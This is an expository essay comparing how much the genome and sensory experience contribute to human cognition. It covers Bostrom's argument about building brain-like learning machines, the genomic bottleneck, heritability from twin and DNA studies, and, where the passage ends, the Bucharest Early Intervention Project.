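# Genes and experience in human cognition, and why inborn brain structure is harder to reproduce than sensory input

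## The question, its terms and the amounts of information involved

An adult's ability to see, speak, remember and reason comes from both the structure that the genome gives the brain and what the senses deliver over a lifetime. Philosophers have argued for centuries over how much each contributes, usually with John Locke representing experience and Immanuel Kant representing structure that the mind brings with it. Geneticists and neuroscientists inherited the argument, as did the people who build artificial neural networks, computer programs in which many simple units pass signals along adjustable connections. To build a machine that learns the way a child does, they would have to supply both a starting structure and a stream of experience, so the practical question for them is which is harder to supply.

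The answer depends on how sensory experience and inborn structure are defined. *Sensory experience* is everything that reaches the brain through the senses during one lifetime, including language and teaching. *Inborn structure* is everything the brain has that does not depend on sensory experience. It includes *inborn wiring*, the connections between neurons that form without such experience. It also includes any *learning rule*, a procedure by which activity changes the strength of connections, because a brain could hardly acquire its first learning rule by learning. Finally, it includes any *inborn drive*, a genetically specified signal that makes some things rewarding, aversive or worth attending to. For example, a rat avoids the smell of fox urine even if it has never met a fox.

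### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early answer in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he estimated when machines might outperform the best human brains. He suggested that, instead of typing in knowledge fact by fact, people could create the software by building a network that works on the same principles as the brain and letting it learn by interacting with adults and objects, as a child does.

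That requires fast enough hardware, the brain's learning rules, a rich flow of sensory input, and an adequate initial architecture to receive that input. He expected the steady growth of computing power to provide the hardware. Neuroscientists did not fully understand the learning rules, but he thought there might be as few as two or three, such as learning from reward and strengthening the connections between neurons that fire together.

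Bostrom spent three sentences on sensory input. Video cameras, microphones and touch sensors available at the time could supply it, and robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let the system act on the world. He called the brain's initial structure "a more serious problem". Genes have already given a newborn's brain a structure. Neuroscientists could not yet describe that structure or tell how much of it a simulation had to preserve, so engineers might end up writing much of it by hand.

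Bostrom thought the brain probably does not hold a vast inborn design. He raised the possibility of "a colossal amount of genetic hardwiring" as something that could make the project unexpectedly difficult, then gave reasons to doubt it. The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain that does much of perception, language and reasoning, is plastic, so when early injury destroys one area, others can often take over its work. It is also remarkably uniform, with the same layers and kinds of circuit across regions and even across species. Humans pulled ahead of the other apes in so short a time that evolution cannot have built much specific content into the extra cortex.

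He made an exception for older parts of the brain such as the hippocampus, which people need to learn new facts and which no other region can replace. He also addressed the objection that whales and dolphins have bigger cortices than people but no comparable language. He replied that the difference might be due to a few basic parameters, or even to a missing drive to learn about abstract relationships. On this basis, he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscience might know enough by about 2012, which proved too early.

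Bostrom claimed that inborn structure is harder to supply than sensory input, and separately estimated that the structure is probably small. Evidence against one of these claims is not automatically evidence against the other, because something small can still be very hard to supply, as a lost password is.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about genes and the mind tend to conflate three questions: what explains the differences between individuals, what a brain has before experience, and what a designer must supply.

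Geneticists who study differences between people usually report *heritability*, the share of variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. They may also compute a *polygenic score*, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Neither number measures how much the genome contributes to building a brain. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, for example, has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, the junctions at which one neuron signals to another. According to the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019), this wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Because these individuals have practically the same genome, the heritability of any small differences between their nervous systems is close to zero, even though the genome specifies the wiring in detail. In *The Genomic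 Code* (2024), Mitchell and Cheney also separate these two matters. They first ask how a genome encodes a cat and not a dog, and then how variation in the genome leads to variation within a species.

To find out what a brain has before experience, researchers need animals whose experience they know. The cleanest method is *controlled rearing*, in which the experimenter raises an animal from birth and controls what it sees, hears or touches.

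In animals, Zador points out, evolution adjusts the genome over generations while learning adjusts the brain within a life, but the training of an artificial network has to do both jobs. A designer with enough data might therefore let training discover some of what an animal inherits. Training can never discover all of it, because every learner needs an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes it prefer some conclusions over others that fit the same data. For example, the obvious next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but a polynomial with five adjustable coefficients can pass through all four points and continue with 42, or any other number. The four points give no reason to reject that polynomial, so the preference for a straight line has to come from something other than the data.

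The terms "heritable", "innate" and "present at birth" are also easily confused. "Heritable" describes differences within a population, "innate" describes where a trait comes from, and "present at birth" describes only timing. Vocabulary size can be heritable, because genetic differences may affect how readily people learn words, but nobody has an innate vocabulary. An innate trait can also appear after birth. When a young rat first explores outside its nest, cells in its hippocampus begin to fire at particular places, forming a map. Zador counts the tendency to form such maps as innate and the content of each map as learned. A newborn may already have learned something, because a foetus can hear.

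*Spontaneous activity* is neural firing that the developing brain generates itself and that shapes wiring before the senses work. It is hard to classify as either inborn structure or experience. It needs no sensory experience, so whatever it builds counts as inborn structure under the definition above, but it changes connections through activity, as experience does. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, mention that simple rules that depend on use can make the orientation columns of the visual cortex, groups of cells that respond to edges at the same angle, organise themselves. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) treats emergence, the self-organisation of the network, as a third factor beside nature and nurture. However spontaneous activity is classified, a designer has to reproduce either the firing or the wiring it leaves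 behind, because a camera supplies neither.

### The genome against the wiring

DNA has four letters, so each letter takes two bits, a bit being one yes-or-no choice. The human genome has about 3 billion letters:

3 × 10⁹ letters × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

The other quantity is the size of a human *connectome*, a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with a thousand connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. To write down one of them, one has to name the neuron at its far end. Naming one item out of eight takes three bits, because 2³ = 8, and naming one out of 10¹¹ takes about 37. The whole list then comes to

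10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The limit set by a genome far too small to list every connection in a large brain is the *genomic bottleneck*.

Zador put the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", or a factor of at least a million. The calculation above gives slightly less, and his later paper with Shuvaev and colleagues gives five to six orders of magnitude. The exact figure depends on the assumptions. Bostrom assumed 5,000 synapses per neuron in his hardware estimate, which would raise the factor to about three million. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the most compact list of connections for the cortex alone would take about 260 terabytes, or about 350,000 times what the genome holds. In the worm, a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons needs about 90,000 bits, and the genome holds about 200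 million. The worm's genome, unlike the human one, is therefore large enough to list every connection.

Most corrections to the 750-megabyte figure lower it, because much of human DNA seems to do nothing. In *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, Graur (2017) derived a ceiling from harmful mutations. The larger the functional share of the genome, the more often new mutations do harm, and the more children each couple must have to keep the population from shrinking. Limits on fertility therefore limit the functional share. The University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported* gives the ceiling as 25 percent and the likely value as 10 to 15 percent, whereas scientists of the ENCODE project, which catalogues the working elements of human DNA, had suggested as much as 80 percent. ENCODE counted DNA as functional if it shows biochemical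 activity, while Graur counted only DNA in which a mutation can do harm. Graur's definition is more useful here because DNA that can change without consequence specifies nothing. By his figures, the genome holds at most about 190 megabytes of working instructions, and more probably 75 to 110, for the whole body, not only the brain. At the 25 percent ceiling, the gap between the genome and the wiring list grows to a factor of about 2.5 million.

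*A framework for parsing heritable information* (2019) counts the arrangement of molecules in the cell from which an organism starts as inherited information, in addition to the DNA. Mitchell and Cheney accept that the egg's proteins set the starting conditions of development, but add that the previous generation's genome directed which proteins went into the egg. The egg is therefore essential, but it is not a second store of design independent of the genome.

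If the genome cannot list the connections, it must hold rules that produce them. In an example from Shuvaev and colleagues, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. Other rules match neurons by the molecules on their surfaces. Bostrom doubted that the brain depends on "an immensely complicated genetic look-up table", and the genome is indeed too small to hold one for the whole human brain. But its size gives much less support to his belief that the inborn part is simple. A hundred megabytes can hold about 17 million words of plain English, or 170 thick books. Nobody knows what share of the working genome bears on the brain, but even a tenth would leave room for a great deal of specific design.

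### What reaches a child's eyes

The usual starting point for sensory experience is an estimate by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, more than a million times the information in the human genome. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes his later, lower rate of about one megabyte a second, which reduces the total to about 10¹⁴ bytes.

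Other researchers get different totals, mostly because they measure at different points. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* goes through the derivation. One eye has 6 million cones, the receptors for colour and detail, and each puts out about 270 bits a second. Human behaviour averages about 10 bits a second across activities such as typing, speaking and solving Rubik's cubes. *The restless brain* reports that the flow of visual information shrinks at every stage inwards from the retina. The table multiplies each rate by the 16,000 hours. Because it applies adult rates to a child, only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

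| Point of measurement | Bits per second | Total by age four | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina | 10¹⁰ | 72,000 terabytes | *The restless brain* |
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 12,000 terabytes | *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* |
| Optic nerve, LeCun in 2024 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1,200 terabytes | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Optic nerve, LeCun later | 8 × 10⁶ | 58 terabytes | *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* |
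| Leaving the retina | 10⁶ | 7 terabytes | *The restless brain* |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 72 gigabytes | *The restless brain* |
| Conscious awareness | 100 or fewer | 720 megabytes or less | *The restless brain* |
| Behaviour | 10 | 72 megabytes | Zheng and Meister |

The totals differ by a factor of a billion. Even for the optic nerve alone, LeCun's 2024 figure is 160 times the one in *The restless brain*. Someone could therefore quote the top of the table to argue that sensory experience supplies far more information than the genome, or the bottom to argue that the two are equal.

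Even an agreed rate would not settle how much the input is worth. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so most of the bits repeat what the child has just seen. A commenter on the online essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* proposed including blind and deafblind people in any such comparison. Someone blind from birth loses almost all of LeCun's 10¹⁵ bytes and still learns to talk and reason, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the volume of input drives intelligence. Frank (2023) puts the lower bound on the words a child hears by the age of five at about 6 million. As text, that is some 36 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's lower figure for vision, but few people would consider language a millionth as important as vision. The value of a bit depends on what the learner can do with it, and therefore on the learner's initial inductive bias.

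The amount of information people remember is a fairer measure of experience than the amount that reaches their senses. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* cites an estimate that one or two bits a second enter permanent memory, which adds up to a couple of gigabits over a long life. That is less than the genome's 6 gigabits, but of the same order. Zheng and Meister conclude that a lifetime's learning and the genome would together fit on a thumb drive, as Discover Magazine reports in *The information entering our brains dwarfs the amount coming out*. The figures are rough, and the memory estimate presumably counts facts people can report better than skills they can't. Still, neither source is vastly larger by this measure, so the quantity of information does not explain any greater difficulty in supplying inborn structure.

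### Short is not the same as easy to find

A short description can be easy to store and copy but still take an enormous amount of work to discover. Fifty letters of DNA hold only 100 bits, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible strings of that length. A machine that tested a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all. The working part of the human genome is millions of times longer than fifty letters.

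Zador notes that "find the network that plays Go as well as possible" is a very short rule for specifying a network. He doesn't mean this as a warning, but the rule leaves all the work of finding the network to whoever carries it out. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun illustrates the general point with a salesman who must visit a number of cities by the shortest route. It is easy to add up the length of a proposed route, but the difficulty of finding the shortest one grows exponentially with the number of cities. He says most interesting problems are like this.

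Blind search is the worst case. Evolution kept whatever worked slightly better and built on that, rather than trying every string, and the methods that train artificial networks also move by small improvements. How much faster this is than blind search is disputed. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), a postscript to an older derivation, holds that selection can add only a few bits per generation to the genetic information that shows in a species' bodies and behaviour. At three bits per generation and twenty years per generation, the last two million years of human evolution would have added about 300,000 bits, or under 40 kilobytes. The physicist David MacKay calculated that sexual recombination allows far more, up to about 10,000 times as much in humans. At his rate, evolution could have filled half the genome in the same period, and the limit would be too high to matter here.

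If the low estimate is right, very little new design separates a human brain from an ape's, which puts a number on Bostrom's third reason. But this helps only a designer who already has an ape's brain to modify. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* contrasts this small addition with the design information already in the mammalian brain, which took hundreds of millions of years to accumulate. Bostrom's argument from the brevity of human evolution does not cover that older information, which a designer starting from nothing would also have to supply.

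### Why structure might be harder to supply than input

Suppose that Bostrom's comparison is right. At least four things could explain it, and they do not stand or fall together.

The most obvious explanation is that instruments can record sensory input but not inborn brain structure. A camera copies what an eye would receive, even if its maker does not understand vision. Sequencing a genome, by contrast, does not produce a wiring diagram. Researchers can trace connections with an electron microscope, but in an adult brain those connections reflect both inborn wiring and experience, and a still image does not show the rule by which they change. If this explanation is right, a good enough connectome, or map of the brain's connections, should remove much of the difficulty. If researchers had a complete map and still could not reproduce the animal's behaviour, the difficulty would have to have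 another cause.

Another possibility is that inborn structure exists as instructions that only a developing embryo carries out. Mitchell and Cheney argue that DNA directly encodes only how strongly certain molecules bind to one another, and they reject the picture of the genome as a blueprint, in which each part of the plan corresponds to a part of the building. These binding strengths control which genes are active in which cell. The embryo's cells decode the genome, and each cell division changes the decoder. Protein folding, membrane tension and the forces between cells do much of the shaping, and the genome contains no description of them because they follow from physics. A designer with the full sequence therefore still lacks the machinery that decodes it. In principle, the designer could instead write different instructions, suited to a computer, that lead to an equally good starting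 structure, but those instructions would have to be found by search.

Searching for a good structure may take the most computation. To judge one candidate, a designer has to build it, let it learn, and see how well it then performs, so every step of the search includes a whole course of learning. Evolution, in Zador's words, drew on "countless quadrillions of individuals". If the amount of computation is the obstacle, it should shrink as computing gets cheaper or search methods improve, which would not be true of an obstacle in embryonic development.

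The last possible explanation is that the parts of inborn structure are hard to test alone. An engineer can check a microphone by listening to a recording, but can judge a drive or a wiring rule only by its effects in a whole system that grows and learns. Those effects may appear much later and depend on other parts. Genetics also suggests that the parts are hard to separate, since most traits depend on very many genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. Mitchell and Cheney illustrate this with an image from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who in 1957 drew development as a ball rolling down a canvas landscape. Ropes beneath the canvas run to pegs that represent genes. Each gene pulls at many points and many genes pull at each point, so loosening one rope can shift the whole surface. Yet breeders can change one trait at a time by selecting for combinations of variants whose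 side effects cancel out. Mitchell and Cheney take this as a sign that separable parts can emerge from a tangled encoding. If they are right about brains too, a designer who has identified the parts may be able to test them separately.

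## Twins, siblings and measured genomes

Nobody can breed people or raise them under controlled conditions, so geneticists who study human cognition depend on naturally occurring comparisons. The oldest is between identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins have practically the same DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins have more similar test scores than fraternal twins, the obvious explanation is that their DNA is more similar.

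### From twin correlations to heritability

In the standard model, differences in test scores have three sources. A is the added-up effect of genetic variants. C is whatever else makes members of a family alike, such as their parents' income. E is everything that makes them differ, including errors of measurement. Each is a share of the total variation, so the three sum to 1. Identical twins share all of A and all of C, and fraternal twins share half of A and all of C:

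identical-twin correlation = A + C

fraternal-twin correlation = ½A + C

Subtracting the second line from the first removes C and leaves half of A, so

heritability = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation).

*The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly* (Haworth, Wright and colleagues, 2010) gives average correlations from earlier studies of general cognitive ability, the factor common to tests of vocabulary, reasoning, memory and so on. The correlation was 0.86 across 4,672 pairs of identical twins and 0.60 across 5,546 pairs of fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 2 × (0.86 − 0.60) = 0.52. The shared environment accounts for 0.86 − 0.52 = 0.34, and everything else accounts for the remaining 0.14. Much of that 0.14 may be measurement error, because scores correlate at only about 0.90 when the same people are tested twice.

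The formula doubles any error in the difference between the two correlations. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and this alone adds 0.05 to the identical-twin correlation, the true heritability would be 42 percent instead of 52. Effects that depend on particular combinations of variants would also raise the estimate, since identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share far fewer. But people tend to have children with partners whose test scores resemble their own, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, which makes the estimate too low.

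### Why the estimates rise with age

Haworth and colleagues pooled six twin studies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands. With about 11,000 pairs, they had more twins than all previous studies combined, enough to compare heritability at different ages.

| Age group (average age) | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability by doubling | Shared environment |
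|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood (9) | 0.74 | 0.53 | 42% | 33% |
| Adolescence (12) | 0.73 | 0.46 | 54% | 18% |
| Young adulthood (17) | 0.82 | 0.48 | 68% | 16% |

The last column gives heritability estimates of 41, 55 and 66 percent from a fuller statistical model. Most people would expect heritability to fall with age, since experiences accumulate. The three age groups draw on different mixtures of studies, which used different tests, so part of the rise could come from differences between the studies. But Mollon (2018) used another method, estimating relatedness from DNA in 6,634 people aged 8 to 21, and also found greater genetic variation in general ability in early adulthood than in childhood.

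*Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development* (Briley and Tucker-Drob, 2013) distinguishes two possible explanations, innovation and amplification. In innovation, genes that made no difference earlier begin to matter, perhaps because the brain reorganises in adolescence. In amplification, the same genetic differences have growing effects. Haworth and colleagues favour amplification, because studies that follow the same children over time find that genes contribute mostly to continuity. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2014) likewise found that genetic factors account for almost all of the increasing stability of children's test results as they grow up.

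Amplification could happen because children increasingly choose their own experiences. If a child finds reading slightly easier than her classmates do, she reads more, asks for harder books and makes friends who read. Over ten years, the small difference becomes large. An identical twin would probably have sought out similar books, so the twin model counts the effect of that reading as part of A.

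If this explanation is right, some of the "genetic" variation is experience that children obtained because of their genes, so the rise from 41 to 66 percent doesn't mean that inborn structure gradually takes over from experience. The inherited difference might be as slight as a stronger liking for certain kinds of input, and twin correlations can't distinguish an inborn drive like that from a better circuit for reasoning.

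### Four ways to use measured DNA

Since the 2000s geneticists have also been able to read people's DNA directly. In a *genome-wide association study*, they examine many places in the genome where people commonly differ and test, across a large group, whether each variant is correlated with a trait. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 34 traits and found that each common variant they could link to a trait explained, on average, only 0.023 percent of the variation in that trait. Published polygenic scores, which combine many variants, predict roughly a tenth of the variation in cognitive ability among unrelated people, and about 14 percent of the variation in years of schooling.

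Researchers can also estimate how much of the variation in a trait all common variants explain together, including those too weak to identify one by one. In *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026) report a figure of about 20 percent for adult cognitive performance. Such a figure measures the direct effect of DNA only if people who carry different variants do not also differ in upbringing, which is doubtful for cognition. A variant that happens to be more common in a prosperous region will be associated with better schools. Parents also shape their child's home, so a variant that makes parents more bookish can be associated with the child's test scores even if it has no effect in the child. Geneticists call this parental effect *genetic nurture*.

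Association studies of common variants also miss rare ones. Wainschtein and colleagues therefore used *whole-genome sequences* from 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers, and excluded close relatives. Even unrelated people differ slightly in how much DNA they happen to share. For any two people, relatedness is the average, over all variants, of

(x₁ − 2p)(x₂ − 2p) ÷ 2p(1 − p),

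where x₁ and x₂ are the number of copies each person carries (0, 1 or 2) and p is the frequency of the variant. Two people who each carry one copy of a variant with a frequency of 1 percent get 48.5 for it. Two people who each carry both copies of a variant with a frequency of 50 percent get only 2, because they could easily match by chance. If pairs with slightly higher relatedness also have slightly more similar test scores, the strength of that relationship gives the heritability.

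Researchers used 40 million genetic variants to estimate the heritability of 34 traits. Their estimates were 32.8 percent for scores on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and 34.7 percent for years of schooling. Rare variants made up about 43 percent of the estimate for schooling, a larger share than for any other trait.

These two estimates depended heavily on adjusting for where people were born. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev reports that the unadjusted estimates for the two traits were 48 to 61 percent. Adjusting for genetic ancestry lowered them to 40 to 43 percent, and adjusting for birthplace in ever finer clusters lowered them to 32 to 34 percent. The same adjustments hardly changed the estimate for height. Wainschtein and colleagues also report that fine-scale geography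 had inflated the uncorrected figures. They stopped at 100 clusters, and Gusev notes that nobody knows whether this removes too little of the variation or too much.

Mate choice also complicated the estimates. A second statistical method gave 46.4 percent for schooling, but correcting for the similarity of couples reduced this to 35.3 percent.

*Sibling regression* avoids the problem of geography by comparing pairs of siblings. Siblings share half of their varying DNA on average, but by chance one pair might share 46 percent and another 54. If the pairs who share more are also more alike in the trait, the cause must be DNA, because neither income nor birthplace affects which half of a parent's DNA each child receives. Researchers must assume that siblings do not influence each other in ways that depend on their genes. Their estimates also include some effects of genes that interact with each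 other or with the environment. The main drawback is that sharing varies so little between pairs that even huge samples give imprecise results.

For education, those results have been low. Gusev cites an analysis of about 80,000 sibling pairs by Markel and colleagues, who estimated a heritability of 7.6 percent with a standard error of 9.5. By the usual margin of two standard errors, the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 26 percent. In Mexico City, Wang and colleagues estimated minus 10 percent, with a standard error of 11. Heritability cannot be negative, so that figure is at least partly noise, but a true value of 40 percent would very rarely produce an estimate that low.

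*Relatedness disequilibrium regression* estimates heritability using the DNA of parents as well as their children. Each child's genome is a random draw from the parents' genomes. Researchers account for how closely the parents of two children are related, and any remaining genetic similarity between the children is due to chance, as in sibling regression. The two children can come from different families, so siblings' influence on each other need not distort the estimate. Gusev considers this the best method available, though it requires DNA from both parents of a great many people. He reports an average heritability of about 30 percent across 14 traits in Iceland, from work by Young and colleagues, but cites no figure for cognition alone.

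### Are twin estimates too high?

For almost two decades geneticists have argued over *missing heritability*, the gap between the 50 to 60 percent heritability that twin studies typically find for common traits and the 20 to 30 percent that common variants explain. Many expected rare variants to explain the gap. The blog post *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that when the whole-genome results came out, both camps agreed the results had settled the matter but disagreed about the answer.

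Both readings have some basis in the results. Wainschtein and colleagues compared their estimates with heritability calculated from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. Measured DNA accounted for about 88 percent of that heritability on average, and 81 percent for fluid intelligence (32.8 percent from DNA against 40.5 percent from relatives). Someone who trusts estimates from relatives can conclude that most of the missing heritability has been found. But those estimates came from relatives of many degrees rather than from comparing identical and fraternal twins, and 40.5 percent is well below what twin studies find in adults. Gusev adds that siblings share more of their environment than cousins do, so similarity between relatives can look genetic when it isn't.

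Gusev argues that twin studies overestimate heritability by a factor of about two. His main evidence is that sibling regression, relatedness disequilibrium regression and whole-genome estimates, applied to three separate datasets, all average about 30 percent, while twin estimates for similar traits average 50 to 60 percent. He doubts that extremely rare variants explain the difference, since including them added only about 0.12 percentage points on average. Gene interactions are also a poor explanation, because sibling regression should detect them, yet its average is no higher than those of the other two methods.

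This argument is good for the average trait but weaker for cognition. The traits are mostly body measurements and blood tests, the three sets barely overlap, and the twin figures come from other groups of people. Individual traits can also differ from the average. For body mass index, sibling regression gives 39 to 55 percent and relatedness disequilibrium regression only about 30, which suggests that interactions matter for that trait. Gusev himself calls whole-genome estimates in unrelated people the wrong tool for education and IQ. That leaves sibling regression on years of schooling, which depend on money and school policy as well as ability.

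A reader who replied to Gusev asked for a single sensible confounder that could produce so large an error. Under the twin formula, lowering the estimate from 52 percent to 26 would require something other than the added-up effects of variants to contribute 0.13 to the identical-twin correlation and nothing to the fraternal one. Dressing twins alike seems unlikely to contribute that much, though several smaller causes together might. The same reader argued that siblings share few important experiences, but twin estimates go wrong if identical twins share *more* experiences than fraternal twins, however few either kind shares.

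Measurement error is a better explanation for the gap between the twin and whole-genome estimates. The UK Biobank's fluid-intelligence test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and its reliability on repeat testing is only about 0.61, against about 0.90 for a full battery. Random error in the scores counts as non-genetic variation. Dividing each estimate by its test's reliability raises the whole-genome estimate from 32.8 to 54 percent and the twin estimate from 52 to 58 percent, which closes most of the gap for the ability behind the test. But the correction also magnifies any confounding by geography or upbringing left in the whole-genome estimate. It doesn't help much with schooling either, since people usually know how many years they spent in school.

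Researchers have also tested polygenic scores within families, where siblings each inherit a random draw of the same parents' genes. In 2026 the developers of a commercial score for cognitive ability tested it on 4,642 sibling pairs from the UK Biobank. It correlated with test results at 0.41 in the whole sample and at 0.36, about 88 percent as strongly, after they removed differences between families. Correcting for the test's unreliability raised the within-family figure to 0.46, which corresponds to about 21 percent of the variation in the underlying ability. The developers kept their method for building the score secret, so outsiders can't verify these predictions. In 2025, researchers who tested other scores on fraternal twins from England and Wales found a larger drop within families.

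The within-family results make it unlikely that direct genetic effects on cognition are close to zero. But they don't confirm the twin estimates, because a polygenic score captures only part of the relevant genetic variation. Estimates of 25 percent and 50 percent for the direct heritability of adult cognitive ability are both defensible at present, and deciding between them will probably require much larger family samples.

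### Common and rare variants as children grow up

Malawsky and colleagues also studied families, using data on 6,495 children from the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, which tested the children's IQ at ages 4, 8 and 16. Many children missed a test, so the researchers estimated the missing scores from other information, such as behavioural tests and birth weight.

The first analysis examined common variants, using polygenic scores for educational attainment and for its cognitive component. Both scores became slightly more strongly associated with IQ as the children grew. The IQ difference associated with one standard deviation of the education score grew by 0.033 standard deviations per decade, or about half an IQ point. The trend for the cognitive component was smaller and reached statistical significance only when the estimated IQ scores were included. The genetic influences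 at different ages were statistically indistinguishable, which fits amplification better than innovation.

Rare damaging variants showed the opposite trend. Each is too uncommon for its effect to be measured separately, so Malawsky and colleagues gave every child a burden score. The score counted the genes in which the child carried a rare, probably harmful variant, weighting each gene by how strongly natural selection removes broken copies of it. Children with higher scores had lower IQs, and this association weakened with age. As a check, the researchers calculated the same score from rare variants that leave the protein unchanged, and it was not associated with IQ.

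In 4,968 families, the researchers could account for the parents' polygenic scores. Doing so reduced the association between a child's education score and IQ by about 0.21 standard deviations, or three IQ points, for each standard deviation of the score. For the cognitive component, the reduction was about two points. The unadjusted association therefore also reflects genetic nurture, ancestry or mate choice. The association's increase with age did not detectably shrink, which suggests that the increase comes from the child's own DNA. The association with rare variants did not drop significantly either, but only 958 families had the necessary data.

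The rare variants may be more informative about inborn structure than the common ones. The common-variant associations grew most among children with high scores, while the rare-variant associations were strongest, and weakened most, among children with low scores. Malawsky and colleagues suggest that this weakening may help explain why some apparently unaffected parents carry the same damaging variant as their child with a developmental condition. If so, some damaging variants slow brain development more than they limit the mature brain. But the researchers inferred this from IQ tests and did not examine brains directly.

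### What heritability cannot show

Suppose a child's reading score equals her aptitude multiplied by her weeks of teaching. A girl with an aptitude of 5 and 20 weeks of teaching scores 100. Those points can't be divided between aptitude and teaching, because without either one she would score zero. Similarly, a heritability of 66 percent does not mean that two-thirds of a particular teenager's ability comes from her genes.

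Suppose that every child in a town gets exactly 20 weeks of teaching. All the differences in their scores then come from aptitude, and if aptitude is entirely genetic, heritability is 100 percent. Yet if the school closed, nobody would learn to read. In a second town, children with the same range of aptitudes get 10 weeks each. Heritability is also 100 percent, but the average score is half as high, and the whole difference between the towns is due to teaching. Even 100 percent heritability within each of two groups is therefore no evidence that a difference between them is genetic.

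Real estimates depend on circumstances in the same way. The twins in Haworth and colleagues' study grew up in four rich countries where nearly every child goes to school. In a population where many children had no teaching, or suffered the severe deprivation that lowers test scores, differences in experience would probably explain more of the variation and heritability would be lower, even with the same genomes. The whole-genome figures come from volunteers of European ancestry in Britain and, although based on measured DNA, are also specific to the population studied.

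For someone trying to reproduce inborn structure, the biggest limitation of heritability studies is that wiring everyone shares adds nothing to heritability, as the worm illustrates. Natural selection makes this worse by removing variants that break essential parts, so people tend to differ less in more important inborn wiring, and the studies can detect less of it.

Even a perfect polygenic score would be only a long list of DNA letters with a weight for each. It would be useful for ranking people who already have human brains, but it wouldn't show how to build one. Most of those letters lie outside the code for proteins. Across the 34 traits Wainschtein and colleagues studied, variants that change the code of a gene accounted for only about 17 percent of the measured heritability. Much of the rest probably comes from variants that affect when and where genes are active, and a variant's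 position in the genome doesn't reveal which brain circuit it alters, or how.

A polygenic score doesn't describe the brain at any particular age. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* points out that a score derived from adults can in theory predict adult ability as well from birth as in adulthood, because inherited DNA doesn't change. But a newborn can't do any of the items on the test. Performance on the test depends on brain growth and years of experience, and the score doesn't describe either.

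## Children deprived of care, sight or language

Twin and DNA studies mostly compare people who had a normal upbringing, so they reveal little about the effects of missing an important kind of experience. Researchers cannot withhold such experience from children, but some children miss it because of neglect, disease or deafness.

### The Bucharest trial

Around 2000, tens of thousands of Romanian children lived in state institutions, most of them abandoned by their parents. They had food and shelter, but each carer looked after many children, and adults seldom talked or played with any one child. The children ate, slept and used the toilet on a fixed schedule. The government was considering foster care as an alternative, and its head of child protection invited American researchers to compare the two in what became the Bucharest Early Intervention Project.

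The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The other 136 were between about 6 and 31 months old. The researchers drew the children's numbers from a hat to assign 68 to foster care and 68 to "care as usual", which at first meant staying in the institution. Bucharest had almost no foster families, so the researchers recruited 56, paid the foster parents a salary and sent social workers to support them. For comparison, they tested 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

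Before the draw, the institutionalised children had an average developmental quotient of 74. The quotient is a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100, so a typical child scores 100. The table gives the average developmental quotient at 42 months and the average IQ at later ages. The average IQ score in the general population is also 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

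| Age at test | Foster care | Care as usual | Never in an institution | Advantage of foster care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 months | 85.7 | 77.1 | 103.4 | 8.6 |
| 54 months | 81.0 | 73.3 | 109.3 | 7.7 |
| 18 years | 73.5 | 64.7 | 94.8 | 8.8 |

Fox, Almas and colleagues followed the children to age 8 in *The Effects of Severe Psychosocial Deprivation and Foster Care Intervention* (2011), and Almas, Degnan and colleagues followed them to age 12 in *IQ at age 12 following a history of institutional care* (2016). Humphreys, King and colleagues give the results at 18 in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* (2022), and report that the advantage ranged from 5.3 to 8.6 points in the earlier tests. IQ compares people with others of the same age, and the tests changed as the children grew, so the falling averages do not mean that the children lost abilities.

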